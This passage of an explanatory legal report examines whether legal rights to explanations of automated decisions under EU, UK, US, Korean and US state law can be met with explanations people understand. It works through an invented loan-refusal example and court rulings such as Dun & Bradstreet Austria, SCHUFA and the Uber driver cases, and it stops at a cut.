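# Can legal duties to explain AI decisions be met with explanations people understand?

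## Legal duties to explain automated decisions

In many countries, a bank that turns down a loan because a computer model gave the applicant a low score is legally required to give some explanation. Similar duties cover automated decisions about jobs, insurance and public benefits. Lawyers often refer to these duties together as the "right to explanation". The oldest, in American credit law, dates from the 1970s. Most of the others are less than ten years old, and several took effect only in 2026. Legislators mainly wanted to let people catch and correct mistakes in decisions about them, and to make it harder for organisations to discriminate unnoticed.

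Two terms from the European Union's AI Act are useful for describing all of these laws. The *affected person* is the individual the decision is about, such as a loan applicant. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses an AI system to make or support the decision, such as a bank.

In an invented example, Ana, who lives in the EU, applies online for a personal loan of €8,000 in December 2026. The bank enters her income, the time she has lived at her address and the number of missed payments on her credit file into a model. Each of these inputs is called a *feature*. The model returns a score below the bank's cut-off, and the bank refuses the loan. Two of the missed payments on the file belong to somebody else with a similar name. What does the law require the bank to do for her?

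### Three senses of understanding

Whether legal duties to explain AI decisions can be met with explanations people understand depends partly on what an explanation is supposed to do for the person who receives it, such as a loan applicant refused by a bank. *Perceived understanding* is how well she says she understands the explanation. Researchers measure it with ratings, such as how far she agrees that she knows why the bank refused her. *Objective understanding* is how well she does on questions or tasks that have right answers, such as whether the model would have approved her with €300 more in monthly income. *Contestation* is challenging a decision by pointing to an error or a bad reason in it. To do this, she has to find the fault and then needs someone with the power to correct it.

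An explanation can easily make people feel that they understand a decision when they don't know which feature counted against them or how the model works. Suppose the bank writes to Ana that its system compared her whole financial situation with that of many thousands of customers, and that her credit history was not quite strong enough this time. The letter is courteous and easy to read, and she may well feel that she understands. But she could not say which feature counted against her, and she would fail almost any test on how the model works.

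Suppose instead that the bank sends her the entire scorecard, with the points for every income band and every number of missed payments, but leaves out the values it holds for her. With some patience, she can work out what the model would do with any applicant. Her objective understanding is excellent, but she still does not know that the bank has recorded two missed payments against her.

Or the letter might be a single line listing two missed payments, in January and February 2026, on a credit card ending 4417. Ana learns almost nothing about the model from this, and she might rate the letter poorly. But she has never had that card, so she can challenge the decision that afternoon.

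Whether any of these letters would satisfy the law is a separate question, and it turns on the wording of each duty.

### The General Data Protection Regulation

In the EU, the starting point is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which has applied since May 2018. Its duties fall on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. In Ana's case, the controller is the bank, and also the credit agency if one calculated the score.

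Article 13 requires the bank to inform Ana when it collects data from her, and Article 14 imposes a matching duty for data the bank gets elsewhere. Under Article 15 she can request the information herself, and the bank normally has a month to reply. All three articles require a controller that takes automated decisions of the kind described in Article 22 to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to set out the significance and expected consequences of the processing for the person. Ana receives the Article 13 notice while she is filling in the form, before there is any decision, so the bank can only describe how the system works in general. A request under Article 15 is her best chance of learning something about her own case.

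Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and that have legal effects for her or affect her in a similarly significant way. A controller may still take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the bank relies on contract or consent, Ana is entitled to have a human intervene, to give her point of view and to contest the decision.

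None of these articles contains the word "explanation". It appears in recital 71, part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding. Academics argued for years over whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation of an individual decision. The Court of Justice of the EU largely accepted that it does in *Case C‑203/22* (2025), on the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court had already held in the 2023 SCHUFA case that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it.

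Article 12 governs the form. The controller has to communicate in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form", using clear and plain language.

For somebody in Ana's position, a lesser-known part of Article 15 may help more than the clause about logic. It entitles her to a copy of the personal data the bank holds about her, and Article 16 entitles her to have inaccurate data corrected. The copy would include the two missed payments, so she could find the mistake without an account of the model, provided she thought to ask for the data and recognised which entries mattered. The EU institutions have been negotiating amendments to the GDPR, but these were not yet law in the summer of 2026, as the law firm White & Case noted in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

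### The AI Act: deployers and affected persons

The EU's 2024 AI Act contains one duty to inform deployers and another to inform affected persons. The difference matters, though people tend to conflate the two when they talk about "transparency".

The duty in Article 13 falls on *providers*, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market. If a software firm sells Ana's bank a scoring system that counts as high-risk under the Act, the firm must build the system so that the bank can interpret its output and use it properly. The firm must also supply instructions with information that is "relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers", according to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 13*. The instructions must include the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances that could lead to risks for health, safety or fundamental rights and,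 where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe any technical ability the system has to produce information relevant to explaining its output. This description is required only "where applicable", so a provider whose system has no such ability may have little to write, but deployers must still be able to interpret the output.

Ana receives none of this information, and Article 13 gives her no right to see it. A manual full of error rates and validation data may also be useless to a loan applicant, even if a credit analyst finds it perfectly clear.

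The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out the right to an explanation under the EU AI Act. An affected person can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses such as hiring, the credit scoring of individuals, the pricing of life and health insurance, and eligibility for public benefits. Article 86 excludes Annex III's entry on critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. The test for harm is unusually generous because it depends on whether the person considers the impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights to be adverse.

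For Ana, "the role of the AI system" would mean being told whether the score alone settled the matter or went to a loan officer along with other papers. "Main elements of the decision" is harder to interpret because the article doesn't define it. A bank could take it to mean that her score fell below the cut-off, or that the bank had counted two missed payments against her, and her ability to contest the decision depends on which of these she is told. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable consumers to challenge AI decisions effectively. That is a sensible account of the right's purpose, but the article doesn't mention challenging decisions or give the person a right to a review.

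Article 86 is wider than the GDPR in one respect. It covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of an AI system's output, while Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions made without real human involvement. But Article 86(3) limits the right to cases where EU law does not already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that Article 86 may therefore have limited practical effect beyond the GDPR right. The argument seems strong for fully automated lending and weaker for hiring or benefits, where a recruiter or official often approves what the system proposes.

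### How the 2026 amendment moved the dates

Under the original Act, Articles 13 and 86 were both due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, gave the two articles different start dates. The legislators justified the change by delays in technical standards and in the appointment of national authorities.

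The amending regulation postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III of the Act to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Article 13 is in Section 2, so it is postponed too. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, among the remedies, so it keeps the general starting date of 2 August 2026, which the amendment did not change. The *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, also records this. The widely used tracking site artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 in *Article 86* and 2 December 2027 in *Article 13*. Short summaries of the change are easy to misread. National Law Review (2026), for example, reported that the date for high-risk systems in employment, education and credit assessment had moved to December 2027, which is correct for the obligations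 in Chapter III but not for Article 86.

Article 86 already gives Ana a formal right to demand an explanation, but it is doubtful that this right will help her much before the end of 2027.

Article 111(2), a transitional rule that the amending regulation also rewrote, limits how the Act applies to systems already in use. If a high-risk system was put into service before the relevant start date of Chapter III, "this Regulation" applies to its operators only if the design changes significantly after that date. Deployers count as operators, as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes in its guide to deployers' obligations. Read literally, the rule means that a bank that has used the same scoring system since 2024 without changing its design owes Ana nothing under the Act, not even an explanation under Article 86. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply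 by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

The grace period can arguably be read more narrowly. In recital 39 of the amending regulation, the legislators explain it in terms of product rules, covering which units a company may keep selling and when a redesign requires the provider to undergo a new conformity assessment. They do not discuss the people deployers make decisions about, so a court might conclude that they never meant to suspend an individual right, although the literal wording still favours the bank.

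The definition of "high-risk" creates another difficulty. The rule that makes an Annex III system high-risk is in Section 1 of Chapter III, and that section does not apply until December 2027 either. A deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk before then. The reply would be that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already exists.

The last, more practical gap is that for sixteen months a person may have a right to ask about an AI system while the Act does not oblige the deployer to tell her that there is one. Article 26 requires deployers to inform people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, but it belongs to Section 3 and now applies only from December 2027. The bank may also owe an explanation before its supplier owes it the Article 13 information it needs to write one. Enforcement was also patchy at the start. FPF's *The AI Act Implementation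 Timeline* (2026) lists only a handful of member states that had, by the summer, notified the Commission of their central contact point for supervision.

### The Consumer Credit Directive

Ana's best claim in the EU probably comes from a more specialised law, the second Consumer Credit Directive (Directive (EU) 2023/2225). It covers personal loans up to €100,000, while mortgages fall under separate legislation. Because member states have to turn a directive into national law, Ana would rely on her own country's statute. Governments had until 20 November 2025 to adopt the rules and had to apply them from 20 November 2026, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2023). Implementation still varied between countries on 22 November 2026, according to Radar Digital's *BNPL in the EU* (2026).

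Paragraph 8 of Article 18, *Obligation to assess the creditworthiness of the consumer* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2023), applies whenever the assessment of creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". This is a much lower threshold than in Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Paragraph 8 still applies when a loan officer reads the score and then makes the decision.

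When the threshold is met, the consumer has a right to human intervention by the creditor. Under the directive, this includes the right to obtain a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also express her own point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the loan decision. The directive groups these rights in one paragraph, so the explanation comes with a person to whom she can object, which Article 86 of the AI Act does not provide.

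Ana has to know that she can ask for an explanation. Under the ninth paragraph, the creditor must tell a rejected applicant about the rejection without delay. Where applicable, it must also tell her that the assessment was based on automated processing, that she has a right to human assessment, and how to contest the decision. The paragraph does not require reasons, so a bank can comply with a letter that doesn't mention missed payments, and Ana learns about them only if she asks. Even then, the directive requires the bank to explain the assessment but does not state that it must name the data values it used. A good explanation would include them, but national courts and regulators will have to decide whether a minimal one may leave them out.

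### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal statute of 1974, prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B implements it. They entitle credit applicants to the reasons for a decision, whether a model or a person made it. Neither gives applicants a right to learn about the logic or system behind the decision.

The duty arises when a creditor takes *adverse action*, which broadly means refusing credit, ending it or making its terms worse. The creditor must normally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either give the reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days. The statement of reasons is generally called an *adverse action notice*. It must give the principal reasons and be specific. Under Regulation B, it is expressly insufficient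 to say that the applicant did not meet the creditor's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

Under the regulation's official commentary, a creditor that uses a scoring system may cite only factors that the system actually scored, and it may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even a surprising or embarrassing one. But the commentary discourages giving more than four reasons because it considers a longer list unlikely to help. The creditor also need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can cite "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short.

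How does a creditor pick the principal reasons out of a score? The commentary permits several methods and describes two. In one, the creditor takes the applicants whose total score was at or just above the pass mark, calculates their average points on each factor, and cites the factors on which the refused applicant fell furthest below those averages. In the other, it makes the same comparison with the average of all applicants. Suppose Ana lived in the United States and her scores looked like this (the figures are invented):

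| Feature | Ana's points | Average just above the pass mark | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 10 | 45 | 35 | 50 | 40 |
| Time at address | 5 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 7 |
| Income | 30 | 34 | 4 | 48 | 18 |

If the bank gives two reasons, the first method selects missed payments and time at address, while the second selects missed payments and income. The bank may send either letter, even though the model and the applicant are the same. If the applicant receives the second letter and tries to raise her income, she would be acting on a reason that barely separates her from the people who just passed.

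Neither letter would show Ana that the missed payments were somebody else's. To find that out, she would depend on another federal statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. A lender that refuses credit based on a credit report must name the agency that supplied it and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute errors in it. The American notice explains little about the model. Combined with the credit report, though, it works fairly well for finding a wrong entry in a file, which is much of what can go wrong with a simple scorecard. It is less obviously suited to a model that uses hundreds of features from sources outside the credit file.

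### The United Kingdom, California, Colorado and South Korea

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten the part on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D in February 2026. Organisations may now take significant decisions without meaningful human involvement on a wider range of legal grounds, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. As safeguards, they must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The British versions of Articles 13 to 15 still require "meaningful information about the logic involved".

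California's privacy regulator has issued rules for technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making in significant decisions about matters such as lending, housing, education, work and health care. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must notify people before using it and, on request, explain in plain language its purpose, the logic it used to process the person's information and produce an output about them, and the outcome of the decision. The state's privacy act exempts data that the federal financial privacy law already covers, so much ordinary bank lending will fall outside these rules.

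Colorado's legislature passed a broader AI law in 2024. As enacted, it required a deployer that used a high-risk system to make an adverse decision to disclose the principal reasons, how the system contributed, and the type and source of the data. The deployer also had to offer a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. This law comes closest of the texts considered here to listing what Ana would need to find her mistake. It was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature moved the date to 30 June 2026, which gave it another session to rework the law. The 2024 wording therefore shows what legislators originally wanted, but it is not a reliable guide to what binds deployers now.

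South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. One of its general principles is that affected people should be able to receive a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria and principles behind an AI system's result, as far as technically and reasonably possible. That qualification gives operators of sufficiently opaque models an argument for explaining less. Operators of "high-impact" AI, which includes loan screening and hiring, must draw up and carry out a plan for explaining results. The government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

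### Whether anyone must test comprehension

The main European and American duties differ in who speaks to whom and about what, and also in the adjectives with which legislators described a good explanation:

| Duty | From whom, to whom | About what | Required form | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Controller to the person, unprompted | Logic, significance and consequences of automated decisions | Concise, transparent, intelligible, in plain language | May 2018 |
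| GDPR, Article 15 | Controller to the person, on request | The same, plus a copy of her data | The same | May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider to deployer | The system, its limits and how to interpret it | Comprehensible to deployers | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to affected person, on request | Role of the system and main elements of the decision | Clear and meaningful | 2 August 2026, with the doubts above |
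| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Creditor to consumer, on request | The credit assessment, its logic, risks and effects | Clear and comprehensible | 20 November 2026, through national law |
| Regulation B | Creditor to applicant, in the notice or on request | Principal reasons for adverse action | Specific | Since the 1970s |

None of these provisions requires anyone to check whether a reader has understood. "Comprehensible" and "intelligible" imply a reader, and a regulator could reasonably ask a bank how it knows that its letters meet the standard. But a bank does not breach the provisions merely by having no such evidence. The adjectives also do not specify which kind of understanding is required. The first letter to Ana, for example, is clear and intelligible in the everyday sense, so if it failed the standard, it would fail for lack of content.

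European data protection authorities have gone a little further, but only in advisory guidance. In their guidelines on transparency under the GDPR, revised in 2018, they described information as intelligible when an average member of the intended audience would understand it, and suggested that controllers who were unsure use user panels and readability tests. Legislation on the AI literacy of staff who operate AI systems has become less demanding. The AI Act originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as best they could, that these staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since the 2026 amendment, providers and deployers need only support its development, and FPF reports that the new text expressly relieves them of guaranteeing any particular level in any individual.

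The closest thing to a testing requirement comes from outside AI and data protection law. Since 2023, the Consumer Duty of the Financial Conduct Authority, the British financial regulator, has required firms, including consumer lenders, to communicate in a way that retail customers are likely to understand. Where appropriate, firms must also test communications before sending them and monitor the results afterwards. The rule is not specific to automated decisions, and the words "where appropriate" leave lenders some room to decide that a refusal letter is not worth testing.

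## What courts and regulators accept as an explanation

### The dispute over whether the right existed

The academic argument over the GDPR began in 2016, two years before the regulation applied. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, researchers at Oxford, told an audience of machine-learning specialists that the law would effectively create a "right to explanation", which would let people ask why an algorithm had reached a decision about them. Their short paper focused more on what such a right would require of engineers than on which part of the law granted it.

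A year later, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi rejected the legal basis for this right in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining why it decided one person's case as it did. A controller can explain the system at any time, but it can explain a particular decision only after making it. They argued that nothing binding in the GDPR requires it to explain the decision. The European Parliament had wanted the right in the articles, but the final text includes it only in recital 71, which is not binding. Article 15 is binding, but its clause about logic repeats Articles 13 and 14, which a controller must satisfy before making any decision. The clause also refers to "envisaged" consequences, which suggests that they are still to come. On this reading, Ana's bank could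 answer her with a page about credit scoring that it wrote long before she applied.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same journal, also in 2017. They argued that "meaningful" information has to mean something to the person who receives it, usually somebody with no technical training, and that the test is whether she can use it to exercise her other rights, such as the right to contest. They also doubted that explaining a system could be kept separate from explaining a single decision. Most models return the same output whenever they receive the same input, so a person with a complete account of the model and a copy of her own data could work out her own result. This is logically sound, though very few loan applicants could do it.

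### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) largely settled what counts as an explanation. The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer identified as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found her insufficiently creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic involved in the assessment. D&B went to court, arguing that trade secrecy entitled it to withhold anything it had not already sent her.

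According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), D&B had sent CK a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score indicated very good credit standing, so it was hard to see how anyone with that score could be too risky for a ten-euro contract.

In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against D&B because CK could not tell from this material how the agency had arrived at its forecast. The ruling became final, but D&B sent nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declared that D&B had fulfilled its duty. CK then sued the city.

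The Vienna Administrative Court then had to decide exactly what D&B must hand over, and appointed an expert. The expert thought that CK needed, at a minimum, the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value she received on each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also thought D&B should give her a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether its account was true. With all of this, someone with patience and a spreadsheet could audit her own score by recomputing it and comparing it with other people's.

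The Viennese judges asked the EU Court of Justice whether information is "meaningful" under the GDPR only if the person can verify it, and whether it must let her contest the decision in a "real, profound and promising way". They also asked what happens when the information is a trade secret or includes data about other people.

### Neither the formula nor every step

The CJEU held that Article 15 gives the person "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced for her. The court reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles do, that the main purpose of the information is to let her give her point of view and contest the decision, and that she cannot do either properly without first understanding the reasons. It cited recital 71 in support but based the right on Article 15 itself, which is binding.

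The judges also compared translations of the GDPR. The Dutch version requires "useful" information and the Romanian "relevant" information, while the English "meaningful" can suggest both that a reader can understand the information and that it is worth having. The court treated these senses as complementary, so an explanation has to be useful as well as clear. The letter that told Ana her credit history was not quite strong enough would probably not meet that standard.

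The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. A complex mathematical formula is not enough by itself. Neither is a detailed description of every step in the computation, because it would not be concise or intelligible enough. The formula was a central item on the Viennese expert's list, so D&B could not have met its duty just by sending CK the list. The court also held that a model's complexity does not excuse a controller from explaining it, and that the person must be able to understand which of her personal data the system used.

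According to the judgment, the Vienna court could find it transparent and intelligible enough to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result, which researchers call a *counterfactual explanation*. The ruling court did not say that this would be enough in every case. Suppose the bank truthfully told Ana that €400 more in monthly income would have got her the loan, but did not mention her two missed payments. The letter would probably fail, since she could not tell from it which of her data the bank had used, but a lender could at least quote the judgment in its defence.

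The court required only part of the verification that the Viennese judges had asked about. The words "actually applied" mean that an explanation must be *faithful*, reporting what drove the model's output rather than a plausible story that fits the decision. But the court did not require agencies to supply the means of detecting an unfaithful explanation, such as the expert's list of other people's scores. A person can check whether the data about her are right by using her separate right to a copy of them. The court also addressed the puzzling favourable score, saying that if the operator had received a different profile, CK was entitled to see it and D&B had to explain how it had reached that result. CK noticed the contradiction only because it was glaring, and someone who receives a plausible but false account has no obvious reason to suspect it.

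Austrian law had generally excluded access to information where it would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that invokes secrecy, or the privacy of third parties, must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. That may not include the formula. Giving the material to an authority makes some sense, because it can hire somebody to read a formula, which most customers cannot do.

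### When a credit score counts as a decision

The credit agency had the duty to explain, even though it was the phone company that refused CK. This follows from the CJEU's 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, the largest German credit agency. A loan applicant with a negative score had asked SCHUFA how it arrived at the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It said that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions.

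If the court had accepted that argument, nobody would have owed the applicant a proper explanation, because the agency would have made no decision and the lender would have known too little about the score to explain it. Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21* describes the dispute as being about probability values that predict a person's future capacity to pay. The court held that calculating such a value is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Rijo (2026) writes in *Explaining automated decision-making* that the ruling brought credit bureaus under Article 22 alongside lenders.

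National courts have since disagreed about how to establish that a lender drew strongly on a score. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), LG Bayreuth, a Bavarian regional court, presumed this whenever the lender pays for the agency's services, and left the other side to rebut it. Two months later, in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), OLG Nürnberg, the appeal court in Nuremberg, held that a mere possibility or abstract danger that the score influenced somebody was not enough.

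Austria's highest administrative court also requires an actual decision before anyone can claim an explanation. In the case before the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), a mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in April 2019, and the data protection authority ordered the credit agency to give him an explanation. A lower court upheld the order after finding that the company could automatically refuse to let customers with bad scores pay by instalments or on invoice. The agency appealed, asking whether it was enough that it might "somehow, somewhere, at some time" have contributed to an automated decision. The judges agreed with the agency and annulled the ruling. They held that the lower court first had to find that someone had made a particular decision about this man, relying heavily on the score, and that the decision had affected him significantly.

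This reading of Article 22 is defensible but awkward for affected people. A shopper who sees only "prepayment" at the online checkout may never learn that a decision was made. Ana is better off because she knows the bank refused her application, but she might still need evidence of how heavily it relied on the agency's score to get the agency to explain that score.

### What Austrian authorities ordered afterwards

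The Austrian data protection authority responded to the Dun & Bradstreet ruling within two weeks, in a circular to the credit agencies' trade body (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). It warned that the standard was now high. A purely general description of the procedure and principles behind a score would probably not suffice, and the answer had to address the individual's own case. The authority repeated the CJEU's suggestion of explaining how different data would have changed the result. It also reminded agencies that they could be fined, and that any agency claiming trade secrecy had to show the authority what it wanted to protect.

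A court order followed in May 2025, in a different complainant's case. The agency's position is recorded in an earlier order, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *TE Bvwg Beschluss 2024/7/1 W108 2230691-1* (2024), which paused the proceedings to await the CJEU. The agency denied having taken any automated decision within the meaning of Article 22, arguing that steering a customer towards one method of payment caused no serious disadvantage. It said it had given its clients a rating of 2.02 and a "traffic light score" of 2, and that income, payment behaviour and line of business mattered most. It explained that ratings between 1 and 3 reflected a clean payment record and a licence to practise certain trades, and that it used socio-demographic data to distinguish between people within that range. For example, it assumed that young people were more likely to default. It argued that everything else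 was a trade secret.

PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that the Federal Administrative Court found the agency in breach of the GDPR. The agency's original three-page answer to the complainant had not adequately explained the purposes of the processing or the logic of the score. The judges rejected its claim of secrecy because it had never specified which details were secret or submitted them for review, despite the court's repeated requests. The court gave the agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation or face enforcement. The order came nearly six and a half years after the complaint, which dated from December 2018.

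The agency's statements to the court are arguably closer to a useful explanation than many letters a customer might get. A 22-year-old who learns that being young lowers her score can object to that. According to PPC Land, the complainant learned the actual scores only through the litigation, and they indicated "very good creditworthiness", so the complainant may have had little to contest.

The authority went further in a September 2025 decision, which the privacy organisation noyb (2025) published in redacted form. It found that a credit agency had violated Article 22 simply by automatically calculating a "RiskIndicator" and passing it on. The agency had also failed to tell the person that automated decision-making was involved, or to provide meaningful and understandable information about its logic and consequences.

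These decisions do more to establish that agencies must answer than to show what a good answer looks like. D&B had offered CK one phrase about equal weighting, and the other agencies had denied or failed to mention that they were taking automated decisions. Judges can condemn such replies without deciding how clear an explanation must be. A harder case would involve an agency that had honestly tried to explain, in a page of plain German listing the main factors, and a customer who still could not work out what had gone wrong. Such a case may eventually come from the German administrative court that ordered SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain individual score calculations, a ruling mentioned in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

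### The Uber and Ola drivers

Dutch courts faced detailed requests for explanations several years before the CJEU did. Drivers for Uber and for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, sued in Amsterdam with the support of a British drivers' union. Some wanted to know why Uber had deactivated their accounts for suspected fraud, and others wanted to know how the apps used their data to allocate rides, rate drivers and set pay.

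In March 2021 the Amsterdam district court rejected most of the claims against Uber. It accepted that a team of employees had reviewed the fraud cases, so those decisions were not based solely on automated processing. Ola, however, had deducted money from drivers' earnings, without human intervention, for rides that its system classed as invalid. The court ordered Ola to explain the main criteria and their role in the decision, so that drivers could understand the criteria and check whether Ola had processed their data correctly and lawfully. This practical test is rather demanding, because it includes the checking that the CJEU later left largely to authorities and courts.

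The Amsterdam Court of Appeal sided with the drivers on most of the important points in April 2023. It considered the human review at Uber little more than symbolic, so it treated Uber's deactivation of some of the drivers as automated decisions. Uber also had to explain its automated pricing, and Ola had to explain the fraud probability scores and earnings profiles it assigned to drivers. The judges drew on guidelines from the European data protection authorities, under which a controller should name the factors behind a decision and their relative weight, at an aggregate level, in a way that helps the person challenge it. Neither company persuaded the court that trade secrecy justified saying nothing. That autumn, the district court found that Uber had still not given two of the deactivated drivers the information it owed them, and penalty payments had by then reached €584,000.

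On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber a much larger sum, €824,990,000, after a separate complaint from France. The case began with 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and had permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority, these counted as automated decisions because no human took part in them.

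The Dutch authority fined Uber partly for missing explanations, but it objected mainly to the lack of human involvement. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists breaches of Articles 22 and 13. The Article 13 breach means that Uber had not told drivers enough about automated decision-making when it collected their data. It does not mean that the authority found the reasons given to an individual driver unintelligible. As PPC Land points out, the published decision does not divide the fine between the two breaches, so nobody outside the authority can tell how much of it was for the poor information.

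Uber has appealed. It disputes the finding on permanent deactivation, saying it has never automated such decisions, and considers the fine disproportionate. According to the company's account in Euronext's *Exclusive Dutch regulator fines Uber 966 million automating driver suspensions*, Uber deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. The authority had already fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly, and Uber is contesting that fine too.

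PPC Land reports that in April 2026 the Dutch authority also opened a consultation on a 31-page draft setting out what it expects under the right to an explanation. The draft covers where general explanations end and specific ones begin, and how far trade secrets can limit disclosure.

### Specific reasons in the United States

Regulation B requires American lenders to give a refused applicant, or offer her, only the specific principal reasons for the refusal. They do not have to explain how those reasons led to it, or describe the procedure and principles as a European credit agency would have to. But the reasons always concern her own application, and she does not have to show first that a machine made the decision.

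The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, addressed what this means for complex models in two circulars. In the May 2022 circular, it took the position that lenders may not use a model that prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, even if the lender says its technology is too opaque to understand. Many lenders rely on *post-hoc explanations*, which a separate procedure computes after the fact for a model that people cannot read directly. The bureau noted in a footnote that these methods only approximate the model. The lender therefore has to be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. This was an unusually direct demand for faithfulness, and it came almost three years before the CJEU wrote "actually applied".

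The circular of September 2023 dealt with the sample form attached to Regulation B, a checklist of common reasons that many lenders tick. The bureau said a lender may not pick the closest item on the list if that item does not accurately reflect the real reason. If an algorithm refuses an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" is probably not an adequate explanation. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of what she buys, it probably has to identify the behaviour that counted against her, not just cite "purchasing history".

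This would have helped Ana only somewhat, because "missed payments" is already a specific reason. The bureau did not ask lenders to add the dates or the account number from which she could recognise another person's debt, so she would still need the credit report to find them.

The bureau labelled both circulars general statements of policy, which impose no legal requirements on lenders. In May 2025, under new leadership, it withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice and announced that it would issue guidance more sparingly. The circulars show how the bureau understood the law in 2022 and 2023, but they may not reflect its current policy. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which the notice did not alter. However, applicants may have lost a regulator inclined to enforce that duty strictly against lenders that use opaque models.

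### Borrowing from the GDPR for Article 86

Deployers have little official guidance on what "clear and meaningful" requires under Article 86 of the AI Act. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on several subjects, including the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 15, but not on Article 86. The Commission may still choose to issue guidance on that article.

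The obvious substitute is the case law on the GDPR. *The Right to an Explanation in Practice*, a study of cases before courts and data protection authorities across the EU, argues that the questions they raise about scope, content and the balancing of interests will return under the AI Act. Dun & Bradstreet is the most attractive precedent, but it does not automatically apply to Article 86 of the AI Act. The CJEU derived its standard from the purpose of Article 15 of the GDPR, which is to let people use their right to contest automated decisions, and Article 86 contains no such right. A court could still apply the standard by relying on recital 171 of the AI Act, under which the explanation should provide a basis on which affected persons can exercise their rights. A bank that told Ana only that her score was below the cut-off would then struggle to comply, since this gives her hardly any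 basis for exercising a right to correct or contest anything.

### Whose understanding the judges considered

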